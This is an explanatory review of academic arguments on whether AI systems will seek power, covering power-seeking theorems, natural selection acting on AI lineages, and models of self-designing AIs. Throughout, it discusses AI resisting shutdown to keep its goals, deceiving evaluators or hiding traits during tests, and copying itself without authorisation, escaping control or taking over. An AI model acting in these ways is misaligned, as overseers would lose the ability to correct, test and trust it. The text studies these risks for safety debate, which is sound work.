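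In a small example, a robot can shut down, or it can stay on and settle permanently in outcome A or outcome B. The robot is patient enough that only where it ends up affects its choice. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three options in six ways.

| Shutdown | Outcome A | Outcome B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on, choose B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on, choose A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on, choose B |
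| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on, choose A |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |

Shutdown is best in two of the six assignments, and staying on is best in four. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A turns any assignment in which shutdown is best into one in which A is best. Every case for shutting down therefore has a matching case for staying on to reach A, and the cases for B are left over. The proof of the theorem pairs cases in a similar way. If staying on gave access to 99 outcomes instead of two, shutdown would be best in only one assignment in 100.

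Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single "game over" state, while a surviving player can reach thousands of other situations. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore best for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

The result depends on how much weight the agent gives to future rewards, which is set by γ. An agent with a γ of 0 maximises only its next reward, so it gains nothing by keeping later options open. The general result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Where that result gives a strict advantage in power, the advantage also holds for values of γ close enough to 1.

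The result is also not true by definition. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. With random rewards, the move to the higher-power state is best with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for most goals.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures, without proving it, that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The paper cautions that its theorem does not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, but trained systems are rarely optimal and often see only part of their surroundings.

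*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later extended the result to systems that do not act optimally. It covers a wide range of decision procedures that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a setting, such as the goal. For trained systems, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states that the prediction holds only insofar as the system optimises the reward function used to train it.

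### What the theorem leaves open

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports the fear of machines seizing control. One of his objections is that the theorem concerns agents avoiding shutdown, and an agent can do that without wanting to rule anybody. Power in Turner's sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want this in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

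This is a fair criticism of the conjecture about resources, but avoiding shutdown still matters, as Thorstad allows. If the theorem applies to real systems, a system with bad goals would usually have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. That would weaken a common reply to worries about misaligned systems, that somebody could just switch the machine off. To prevent shutdown, the system would need some power over the people able to do it, though not necessarily over everyone else or forever.

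In his next objection, he supposes that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is best for most reward functions. In the small case above, replacing shutdown with 98 harmless states would put the best outcome in Dreamland in 98 per cent of assignments.

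Thorstad thinks defenders of the argument have two replies, both unattractive. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers have an easy remedy for the danger. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same. That is more plausible, but then the number of states no longer matters, and the argument relied on counting states to show that agents would avoid shutdown.

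The objection shows that the count of reward functions depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world, but it does not affect Omohundro's chess robot. Dreamland has no chess, so the robot has the same reason to avoid it as to avoid being switched off. An agent with a definite goal in the outside world has a direct reason to avoid shutdown, whatever the count of reward functions.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about what an agent will do by considering what it would do if its rewards were rearranged. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would have made it stay on. In his example, Thorstad rates helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have ended up with them swapped. If we add blackmail and murder to his options,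 most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal, yet he is no more likely to become one.

This seems the most damaging of the objections, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it. They acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They add that it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage bad power-seeking. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, likewise calls the assumed distribution of rewards the known weak point of such theorems. He ranks power without assuming a distribution. In his ranking, one position is at least as powerful as another if the agent could bring about from it every future that it could bring about from the other. Many positions cannot be compared this way. For example, a rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor person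 who can travel cannot be ranked, because each has options that the other lacks.

The theorem therefore describes agents whose goals are completely unknown, but developers know something about the goals of the systems they train. Training could make power-seeking much rarer than the count suggests if it reliably produces concern for people. Training could also make power-seeking more common, because developers want systems that finish long and difficult jobs, and continuing to run and having resources are more useful for those jobs than for a goal picked at random.

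### Agents with random desires

Gallow asks how much follows if we know nothing about what a superintelligence wants. He grants for the sake of argument that it has desires, that it pursues them with perfect rationality, and that they are a random sample of all possible desires. More exactly, he assumes that we have the same expectation of how much the agent will like each possible world, that it is as likely to like a world more than expected by a given amount as less than expected by that amount, and that knowing how much it likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes another.

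Under these assumptions, in any single decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two actions, whether they involve acquiring resources, enhancing its own intelligence or dancing. With three or more actions, some can be more likely than others to be its favourite, but none is ruled out. If there are three, the agent has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each one.

One of the three tendencies Gallow finds is that the agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, if we also assume that the strength of its desire for each world is drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution. An action that could lead to many different worlds usually has a middling overall value, because the agent likes some of those worlds and dislikes others. An action with one certain result is more often the best available, and also more often the worst. This tendency has no obvious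 connection with seizing power. It could even count against self-improvement, because a more intelligent agent might be less able to predict its own later choices.

The agent also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it will later choose between a and b, and can change its desires now so that it will choose a. If it currently prefers b, it should leave its desires alone, and if it prefers a, changing them gains it nothing. Gallow shows that the tendency remains even if the agent cares about the change itself, and he regards goal preservation as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this item in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that rationality about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

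Finally, the agent tends to choose actions that allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. The agent will take the first prize only if it is better than all the others, which is unlikely. The small case with the robot has the same structure. Shutdown beats A in three of the six assignments and B in three, but it beats both in only two.

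This resembles Turner's theorem, but Gallow shows that it is not the same as a tendency to survive. In one example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game and leaves it alive, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately and the rest begin with playing, so an agent with random desires that chooses a whole plan in advance is much more likely to play than to stop.

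These tendencies may also be small. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. Similarly, an agent might be very unlikely to exterminate humanity even if it is more likely to do that than to take up gardening. Gallow concludes that his results give at most weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe, and that people need evidence about the desires real systems will have.

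### When more power is always better

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a conclusion more favourable to Bostrom. He represents an agent's future as a tree that branches at each choice and chance event, with each path ending in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each position in the tree gives the agent a choice of lotteries, which are sets of probabilities for the outcomes. A more powerful position offers a wider range of lotteries.

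Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. He also assumes that its goals are random, but he specifies their distribution less fully than Gallow does. He assumes that any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as one that rearranges the same values among the outcomes, that no range of assignments is impossible, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

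He then proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. The agent can never do worse in the first position, because its favourite lottery from the second is still available, and for some goals it does better. If the first position extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1 and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

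The result is weaker when one position merely contains a copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled. The agent is then at least as likely to choose the position with the larger set, and it is more likely to do so if the copy lies inside the larger set without touching its boundary.

Tarsney uses these results to support several items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can no longer act, so it has only one lottery left. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, it keeps that option and usually has others. Free information cannot reduce an agent's options, because the agent can ignore what it learns. I. J. Good, who described the ultraintelligent machine, published a closely related theorem in 1966. Money, energy and computing power come close to expanding an agent's options in every direction, though Tarsney notes that this involves a good deal of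 idealisation.

Gallow and Tarsney differ mainly over what counts as the same outcome. In Tarsney's model, an agent that survives and does nothing can reach the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. In Gallow's, the agent may also care about how an outcome came about, so these count as different outcomes and it might strongly prefer either one. Tarsney's assumption seems natural for a paperclip machine, which cares only about the number of paperclips. Gallow's allows for a system that, like most people, dislikes certain ways of getting what it wants. Tarsney recognises this possibility but replies that, if we know nothing about the agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. However, developers can try to train a system to dislike seeking power.

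Tarsney also proves a result that limits his own case. Most real choices gain some options and lose others, and no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with random goals would prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome will choose the first position. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/4 instead of 1/9. We cannot say which position gives more power in a useful sense without knowing what kind of agent it is.

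This difficulty shrinks as power becomes nearly absolute. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty could get nearly everything it could get from any other position, so most maximisers would have reason to seek such power unless they were already doing very well or stood to lose a lot by trying. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict very little in a world with many strong competitors, where nobody can hope for that much power and seeking it is dangerous. His result implies that the danger depends heavily on how far one system could get ahead of its rivals and of people.

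Even then, one agent's power does not have to reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that the group would accept any topping one of them suggested, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, so a system that seeks power has a reason to disempower people only if their aims conflict with its own.

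Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument for catastrophe deserves, since aligning AI systems may not be very hard. But he points out that nobody needs a precise probability to be concerned, and that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough.

### Do real systems maximise anything?

All these results describe agents that choose, at least approximately, the best available action according to fixed goals. Real AI systems may not do this. Gallow asks why a system could not play chess, write emails or direct air traffic without wanting anything, as most technology does. Thorstad also notes this doubt, but his argument does not depend on it.

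According to a well-known argument, capable systems will become maximisers. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each exchange it prefers. A trader could repeat these exchanges until the agent had no money left. Agents that maximise expected utility avoid such sure losses, so training that punishes losses should gradually produce maximisers. Tarsney is sceptical of this argument. One gap in it is that training punishes only the losses that occur in training, so a system that never meets such a trader there has no need to become consistent.

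It is reasonable to doubt that systems built on language models will maximise a single goal, because nothing in their training guarantees one that they pursue everywhere. But a system can seek some power without maximising anything. The chess robot only needs to recognise that it cannot finish the game while it is off, and act to stay on. Programming agents already plan around obstacles to finishing their tasks, and being shut down is such an obstacle.

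A system that maximises something has reason to seek more power than one with a task it can finish. An agent assigned to repair a program has a reason to stay on until the repair works, but no obvious reason to govern the world afterwards. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible never finishes, because it can always make another. Some ordinary assignments are similarly open-ended. For example, a company that tells an agent to increase its profits has not said how much profit would be enough.

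## Would natural selection make AI systems selfish?

The case for instrumental convergence concerns what a system would do if it reasoned well about how to reach its goals. Many people suspect that the desire for power comes from evolution instead. Human beings compete for status, land and mates because their ancestors gained by it, and machines have no such ancestors. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear domination by AI confuse intelligence with motivation. In his view, the competitive process of natural selection gave human beings both cleverness and a desire to get the better of others, but engineers can build cleverness without that desire.

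The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made the same argument in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). They write that intelligence, like horns, can help an animal dominate others but doesn't create the desire to do so. Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals, yet the females live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. The males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

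In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) traces such instincts, and all other values, to the need for self-maintenance. An organism has to keep taking in resources and rebuilding itself, or it dies. Evolution has therefore given animals internal substitutes for natural selection. For example, an animal that dislikes bitter tastes spits out a poisonous berry before the berry can kill it. A language model does not maintain itself. It produces text for people and takes its goals from their prompts, so Heylighen concludes that it has no motive of its own to survive or compete for resources.

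Instrumental convergence is one reply to this argument, since Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stay on without having any instinct. Another reply accepts that creatures are selfish because of selection, but holds that AI systems are beginning to undergo selection too. This would supply something that, according to *Instrumental succession* (2026), Omohundro and Bostrom never clearly identified, which is how a machine would first become disposed to preserve itself. The elephants fit this second reply rather well, since males and females compete for mates differently and the males are the ones that fight. If AI systems had to compete to survive, they might acquire similar desires.

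### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, develops this reply at length. Dan Hendrycks is a computer scientist at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. He begins with three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated in 1970. Natural selection occurs in any population that meets them:

1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
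2. Retention: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread more than others.

The conditions do not require genes, or even living things. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Developers revised them constantly, users abandoned the slow and insecure ones, and rivals imitated the successful ones. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022, and its replacement uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

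AI systems easily meet the conditions for natural selection. Firms, armies and private users want different things from their agents and adapt them accordingly, which produces variation. Developers copy a model and adjust it, or reuse its design and training data for the next one, so later systems resemble the earlier ones they came from. A line of systems related in this way is an *AI lineage*. Fitness differs because people adopt some systems more widely than others.

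Hendrycks then argues that competition will weaken human control over this process. A company that uses an AI system to write advertisements will check its work carefully at first. After a year without mistakes, checking looks like a waste of money, and the company may let the system plan whole campaigns, then give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Firms that hold back lose business to competitors that delegate more. Hendrycks imagines military leaders facing a harsher version of this choice. If they expect a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons by using them, but certain defeat without them, they might rationally accept the risk.

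The next step in the argument is that selfish systems will tend to win. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it does better whenever it can profit from a crime without being detected. People are also more likely to switch off a system that is easy to remove than one that has become part of a company's daily operations. A system can also spread by appearing more useful than it is. These traits can become common without anyone wanting them, and many generations of AI systems could pass within one human generation.

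Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already favours performance over control. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later turned to neural networks, which perform better but are much harder to understand.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an individual's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whatever the individual intends. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers are then ready to mate again sooner. By this definition, Hendrycks says, an AI system that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly. The definition would also cover a spreadsheet program that replaced bookkeepers. His more alarming conclusion, that AI systems will deceive people and resist their control, requires a narrower kind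 of selfishness, which Lewontin's conditions alone do not establish.

### Kinship, reciprocity and the proposed remedies

Natural selection has also produced much kindness. Vampire bats feed group members that found no blood that night, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving the colony. Hendrycks examines the mechanisms behind such behaviour and doubts that they would protect people from AI systems.

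In reciprocity, an animal helps another that is likely to return the favour or improve the helper's reputation. This could keep AI systems cooperative while people have something to offer them, but once the systems are far more capable, Hendrycks expects people to matter to them about as much as ravens matter to us. Kin selection favours helping relatives, who probably carry the same genes. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. People are more closely related to cows than to any AI system, so kin selection could lead AI systems to favour each other over people. Groups of cooperative individuals may also outcompete other groups, but chimpanzees are often generous within their own troop and vicious towards others, and a group of only AI systems might do better without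 human members.

Hendrycks does not think the outcome is inevitable. He proposes several imperfect safeguards and hopes that each will catch failures the others miss. Developers could train systems to respect a range of moral views by simulating a parliament. If people thought utilitarianism had a 40 per cent chance of being correct, for example, its delegates would hold 40 per cent of the seats and have to bargain with the others. A separate module could act as an artificial conscience and veto harmful actions, and researchers could examine a network's internal workings for signs of deception. Cooperating AI systems could restrain any system that tried to dominate the rest, though this would fail if one became stronger than all the others combined, or if they conspired against people.

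He also recommends government regulation, and cooperation between companies and nations to reduce the competitive pressure itself. More controversially, he advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which systems survive.

### Domestication

Dog breeders have that ability, and they have made dogs gentle with people even though the two species are not closely related. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this comparison in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, they inherit their temperaments, and breeders kill aggressive animals or prevent them from reproducing.

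Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that selection will act on AI systems, then predicts selfishness from what happens when nobody chooses the survivors. Hendrycks sets the distinction aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but argue that it determines which traits will spread.

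The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, variation comes mostly from small, undirected changes, offspring inherit traits only from their parents, and no intelligent agent selects among them. AI development differs in each respect. Engineers make large, planned changes, and companies borrow ideas from competitors, so a system can inherit features from several lineages. Most importantly, people decide which systems to build, release and discard. OpenAI built GPT-5, for example. It did not emerge from GPT-4 making slightly altered copies of itself and competing with other language models in the wild.

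*Domestication* is selection in which people decide which individuals reproduce. If AI systems are domesticated, selection might make them steadily more obliging. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, expects that a system that failed to do what people want would "soon die out", while those that served people slightly better would multiply.

Domestication does not guarantee safety, however. Some people breed dogs to be aggressive, and such dogs may attack even their owners. An army that selected AI systems for lethality would be domesticating them in the same way.

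Breeders also get traits they did not choose. *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”* describes how Charles Darwin distinguished deliberate breeding from "unconscious selection", in which traits accumulate without anyone intending it. He thought unconscious selection had played a fundamental role in the history of domestication, since natural selection continues to operate in surroundings that people have made. Similarly, a company that keeps whichever AI assistant its customers use most could be selecting for flattery and for being hard to give up, as well as for usefulness. Domingos's argument assumes that people can tell whether a system serves them or only seems to.

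### Traits that systems might hide

An advanced AI system, unlike a dog being bred, might understand how people were selecting it. If its goals included survival, it could behave obediently until it was no longer at risk. Hendrycks compares this with Volkswagen cars whose software reduced their emissions during official tests. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's observation that human societies have punished aggressive people for thousands of generations without eliminating aggression, because such people usually restrain themselves when they might be caught.

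Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For the process to be Darwinian, each generation would also have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever noticing the selfishness and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect this.

The charge of circularity seems mistaken, because every Darwinian explanation starts from variation that selection did not create. A cold winter can favour rabbits with slightly thicker fur only if some already exist. Training sometimes gives AI systems unintended goals, and if a few of those goals made a system want to avoid replacement, selection by fallible testers could preserve them. The demand for a gradual build-up is more reasonable. Developers who examine each new model have many chances to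 notice a trend, although some leading systems can now recognise when they are being tested.

Boudry notes in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that deception in biology helps the deceiver's genes spread, even when the deceiver understands nothing, as with a moth whose wings mimic something else. He argues that a language model has no comparable stake, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He sees its apparent deception as an imitation of human deceivers, just as a chatbot's declaration of love is an imitation of human lovers. He also quotes the researcher Eric Drexler's remark that selection in AI development acts on parameters, designs and training procedures instead of "whole systems facing survival pressures".

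This is probably right about much of the deception seen so far, but too strong as a general claim. Developers keep and build on models that impress testers and customers, so habits that lead people to overrate a model are more likely to reach its successors. Selection acts on parameters and not on whole systems, but that makes little difference here because a habit of misleading people would be stored in the parameters.

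### Competition in other dangerous industries

Even if every developer wants obedient AI systems, competition could produce systems that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich test this worry against two other technologies. Aviation has become much safer under fierce competition, because passengers care about safety and airlines lose business after accidents. For example, the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy and even counting its accidents, although early critics predicted that companies racing to build cheap reactors would let standards slip.

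Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear power. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in many ways that nobody has listed. Engineers also understand reactors far better than neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply that such ignorance is normal in breeding. For most of history, farmers bred crops without knowing about DNA, and some of their potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but their selection was not blind in the way that favours selfishness.

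These cases show that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, but not that competition makes it safe. Strict regulation and liability laws did a great deal to improve safety in both industries. Airline passengers also have an unusually strong interest in safety because a crash could kill them, whereas the buyer of an AI agent may profit from behaviour that harms someone else, as in Hendrycks's example of the agent that breaks the law without getting caught. We also can't infer much from either industry about armies at war, which choose weapons mainly for their effectiveness and may not have time to test them.

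### Going feral

An animal population *goes feral* when it escapes human control and breeds on its own. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. AI systems would go feral if they copied themselves without supervision. If the copies also varied and competed for computing time or money, blind selection would begin. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that such selection could gravely endanger human societies, since the surviving systems might resist being altered or switched off. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry notes that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

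Boudry and Friederich think that superintelligent systems that escaped human control would be more likely to plan their own development than to evolve blindly, just as people increasingly direct the evolution of crops and livestock. They expect blind selection to matter less as intelligence increases. This is a good objection to the claim that natural selection will shape the most advanced machines, but it offers people little comfort, because systems that had taken charge of their own development would no longer be under human control, whatever traits they chose.

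### Evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, takes a position close to Hendrycks's. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they expect such systems to appear soon. They contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control.

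Eörs Szathmáry is known for his work with John Maynard Smith on major evolutionary transitions, rare events that change what kind of thing evolves. In one, single cells joined to form bodies that reproduced as units. He warns that evolvable AI could bring about another, in which machines replace or dominate people. The AI would not need to be superintelligent to do this. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from his institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, even the simple rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects. AI systems also use resources that people need, so a population of AI systems that copied themselves efficiently would eventually take some that were vital to human survival.

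The researchers give two reasons why breeding might not remain under control. The first is that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes it. Antibiotics, for example, have produced resistant bacteria. The second is that AI developers are selecting for intelligence, which could make systems better at deceiving people and escaping. Animal and plant breeders have chosen traits that do not affect breeders' control over reproduction, such as thicker wool in sheep.

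The comparison with antibiotics is weaker than it looks. Resistant bacteria multiply on their own, whereas a model that fools its testers spreads only if people copy it. Until systems can copy themselves freely, imperfect control favours those that appeal to people, sometimes by misleading them. That is still a problem, but a slower one. The argument about intelligence is more persuasive, because it applies even if people keep choosing which systems to copy and no system starts out selfish. Developers could offset the effect by also selecting for controllability, but only if they could measure it reliably and would accept some loss of performance.

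Boudry replied in the same journal and in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He observed that the paper's examples from cutting-edge AI development are cases of breeding. Engineers generate many versions of a prompt or model, score them and keep the best, but people define the scores and control reproduction at every stage.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding itself can go wrong. People can judge a complex system only by how it behaves, and such tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security weaknesses to make unauthorised copies. They accepted that these abilities did not evolve, but worried that a system with such abilities could start an evolving population.

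Boudry replied that dog breeders also judged only by behaviour and appearance for thousands of years. That is true, but a badly bred dog can harm only a few people, while developers may release a flawed model to millions of users at once. He also argued that feral systems might not destroy their hosts, since parasites almost never wipe out a host population and viruses often become less lethal. But evolution does not always make parasites less harmful, and a parasite benefits from sparing its host only while it needs one.

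The two sides disagree more about timing than about policy. Müller and his colleagues want people to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry rejects their appeal to the precautionary principle, which he blames for harmful opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. But he supports banning the release of self-replicating agents.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

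Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurements. They propose assessing both the model and the software surrounding it.

The simplest measurement would be how many copies are running without anyone's approval. If an agent copies itself to another computer during an experiment and researchers then delete it, it is still domesticated. A population that survived for months on computers whose owners did not know about it, or that earned the money to rent its own, would be feral. It would also matter whether the copies had heritable differences that affected how well they spread. Most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, so they hardly evolve unless people rewrite them.

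Researchers could test Hendrycks's argument on systems that remain under human control by comparing successive models in the same lineage. The argument would gain support if deception and resistance to shutdown increased from one version to the next despite developers' efforts to remove them. If such behaviour instead rose and fell with changes in training, that would suggest that developers still controlled which traits were selected. The tests would have to use situations that the models did not recognise as tests, since otherwise a decline might only mean that the models had become better at hiding the behaviour.

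Dog breeders made dogs gentle by refusing to breed from the ones that bit people, even when those dogs were otherwise valuable. The comparison holds for AI if developers withdraw a profitable model when they find that it deceives its users, and if customers can manage without it. If developers keep selling the model and train its successor in the same way, they are selecting for deception, even if they don't intend to.

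## What do mathematical models of AI evolution predict?

Hendrycks and his critics agree that some kind of selection acts on AI systems, but disagree about which traits it would favour. They argue mostly in words, but two mathematical models from 2026 have exact assumptions, so we can check what follows from them. In the first, AI systems design their own successors, and people decide which successors get computing power. In the second, AI systems sometimes fail together and rely on people to restore them, which could give them a reason to help people.

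### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, begins with the standard theory of biological evolution and then changes the parts that do not fit AI. Its main tool is the Price equation, which describes how the average value of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Let z be an individual's value for the trait and f its fitness, meaning how much it reproduces. Then:

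change in average z = Cov(f / average f, z) + average of (offspring's z − parent's z)

The first term, a covariance, measures selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The second term measures how offspring differ from their parents, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

Now let the trait be fitness itself, and suppose that offspring are exact copies of their parents. The second term disappears, which leaves Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection:

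rise in average fitness = variance of f / average f

A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness never falls. For example, if half the members of a population leave one offspring each and the other half leave three, the average is 2 and the variance is 1. The next generation's average is 2.5. But if mutations made offspring 0.5 less fit than their parents on average, they would cancel the gain.

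Most mutations are harmful, so the fittest type does not always win. If almost any small change ruins its offspring, it can lose to a less fit type whose offspring tolerate change. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

### A tree of self-designed programs

Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible. An AI system that designs its successor could change almost everything at once, and its later descendants would be very unlikely to return to the original program. Harris therefore replaces random mutation with an infinite tree in which no program appears twice. The first program is at the root, and each program branches to the successors it might design, each with some probability.

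In this model, fitness is the amount of computing power that people give to a program's descendants. People control fitness but not which successors a program proposes.

Average fitness can now fall forever. In the simplest case, every program designs exactly one successor, which is slightly less fit than itself, so selection has no variation to act on. A capable system might design a worse successor because, as Harris notes, a temporary loss of fitness could be a necessary step towards later success.

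A program's own fitness is therefore a poor guide to how its descendants will do. Harris measures their long-run success with the *lineage exponent*. Start with one unit of a program, and let Z(t) be the total quantity of its descendants after t generations. The lineage exponent is:

g = limit of Z(t)^(1/t) as t grows

A program's lineage exponent is the long-run average growth factor of its lineage per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A's lineage contains 3 units and B's contains 512. Their lineage exponents are 1 and 2.

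A descendant cannot have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. When all these limits exist, any branch with a lower exponent than the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, even if it flourishes for a while.

### When fitness reaches its maximum

Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies. Harris calls the second condition *η-locking*.

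The explanation starts with a fitness level slightly below the maximum. Some locked copies will have a higher fitness than this, so their numbers will multiply by more than that level in every generation. Every other program either has a fitness no higher than the chosen level or loses a share η of its offspring to the locked group. The rest of the population therefore grows more slowly, and its share of the total shrinks to zero. The same argument works for any level below the maximum, however close.

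Under a weaker condition, each program has a probability η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. Long-run growth is then at least η times the maximum, but average fitness can keep rising and falling.

η-locking is demanding. Developers do store old versions of their models, but here the old versions must keep running and multiplying. Harris also shows that locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, so self-design nearly stops. If fitness has no upper limit, the guarantee fails, because each breakthrough can swamp all the earlier locked copies and bring a new crop of failures with it.

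Maximum fitness may not be good for people either. If one rare program could cause unlimited harm, the expected benefit to people could collapse even as nearly all programs approached maximum fitness.

### When deceiving evaluators pays

Harris then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it:

f = f(capability) + f(deception)

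He assumes that programs pass on the two traits independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. Under η-locking and limited fitness, the total approaches its maximum, so both of its parts must approach theirs. Selection therefore favours programs that are as capable and as deceptive as possible.

Even a small advantage from deception would matter. Suppose capability can contribute at most 10 to fitness and deception at most 2. If an honest lineage grows tenfold per generation and a deceptive one grows twelvefold, the ratio of the honest lineage's size to the deceptive one's falls to less than 3 per cent of its starting value after 20 generations.

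People control all the computing power throughout this model, so the result does not depend on any system escaping. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that domestication alone would keep AI systems honest. But Harris assumes, but does not prove, that deception increases fitness. If evaluators caught most deceivers and took away the deceivers' computing power, deception would reduce fitness and selection would remove it.

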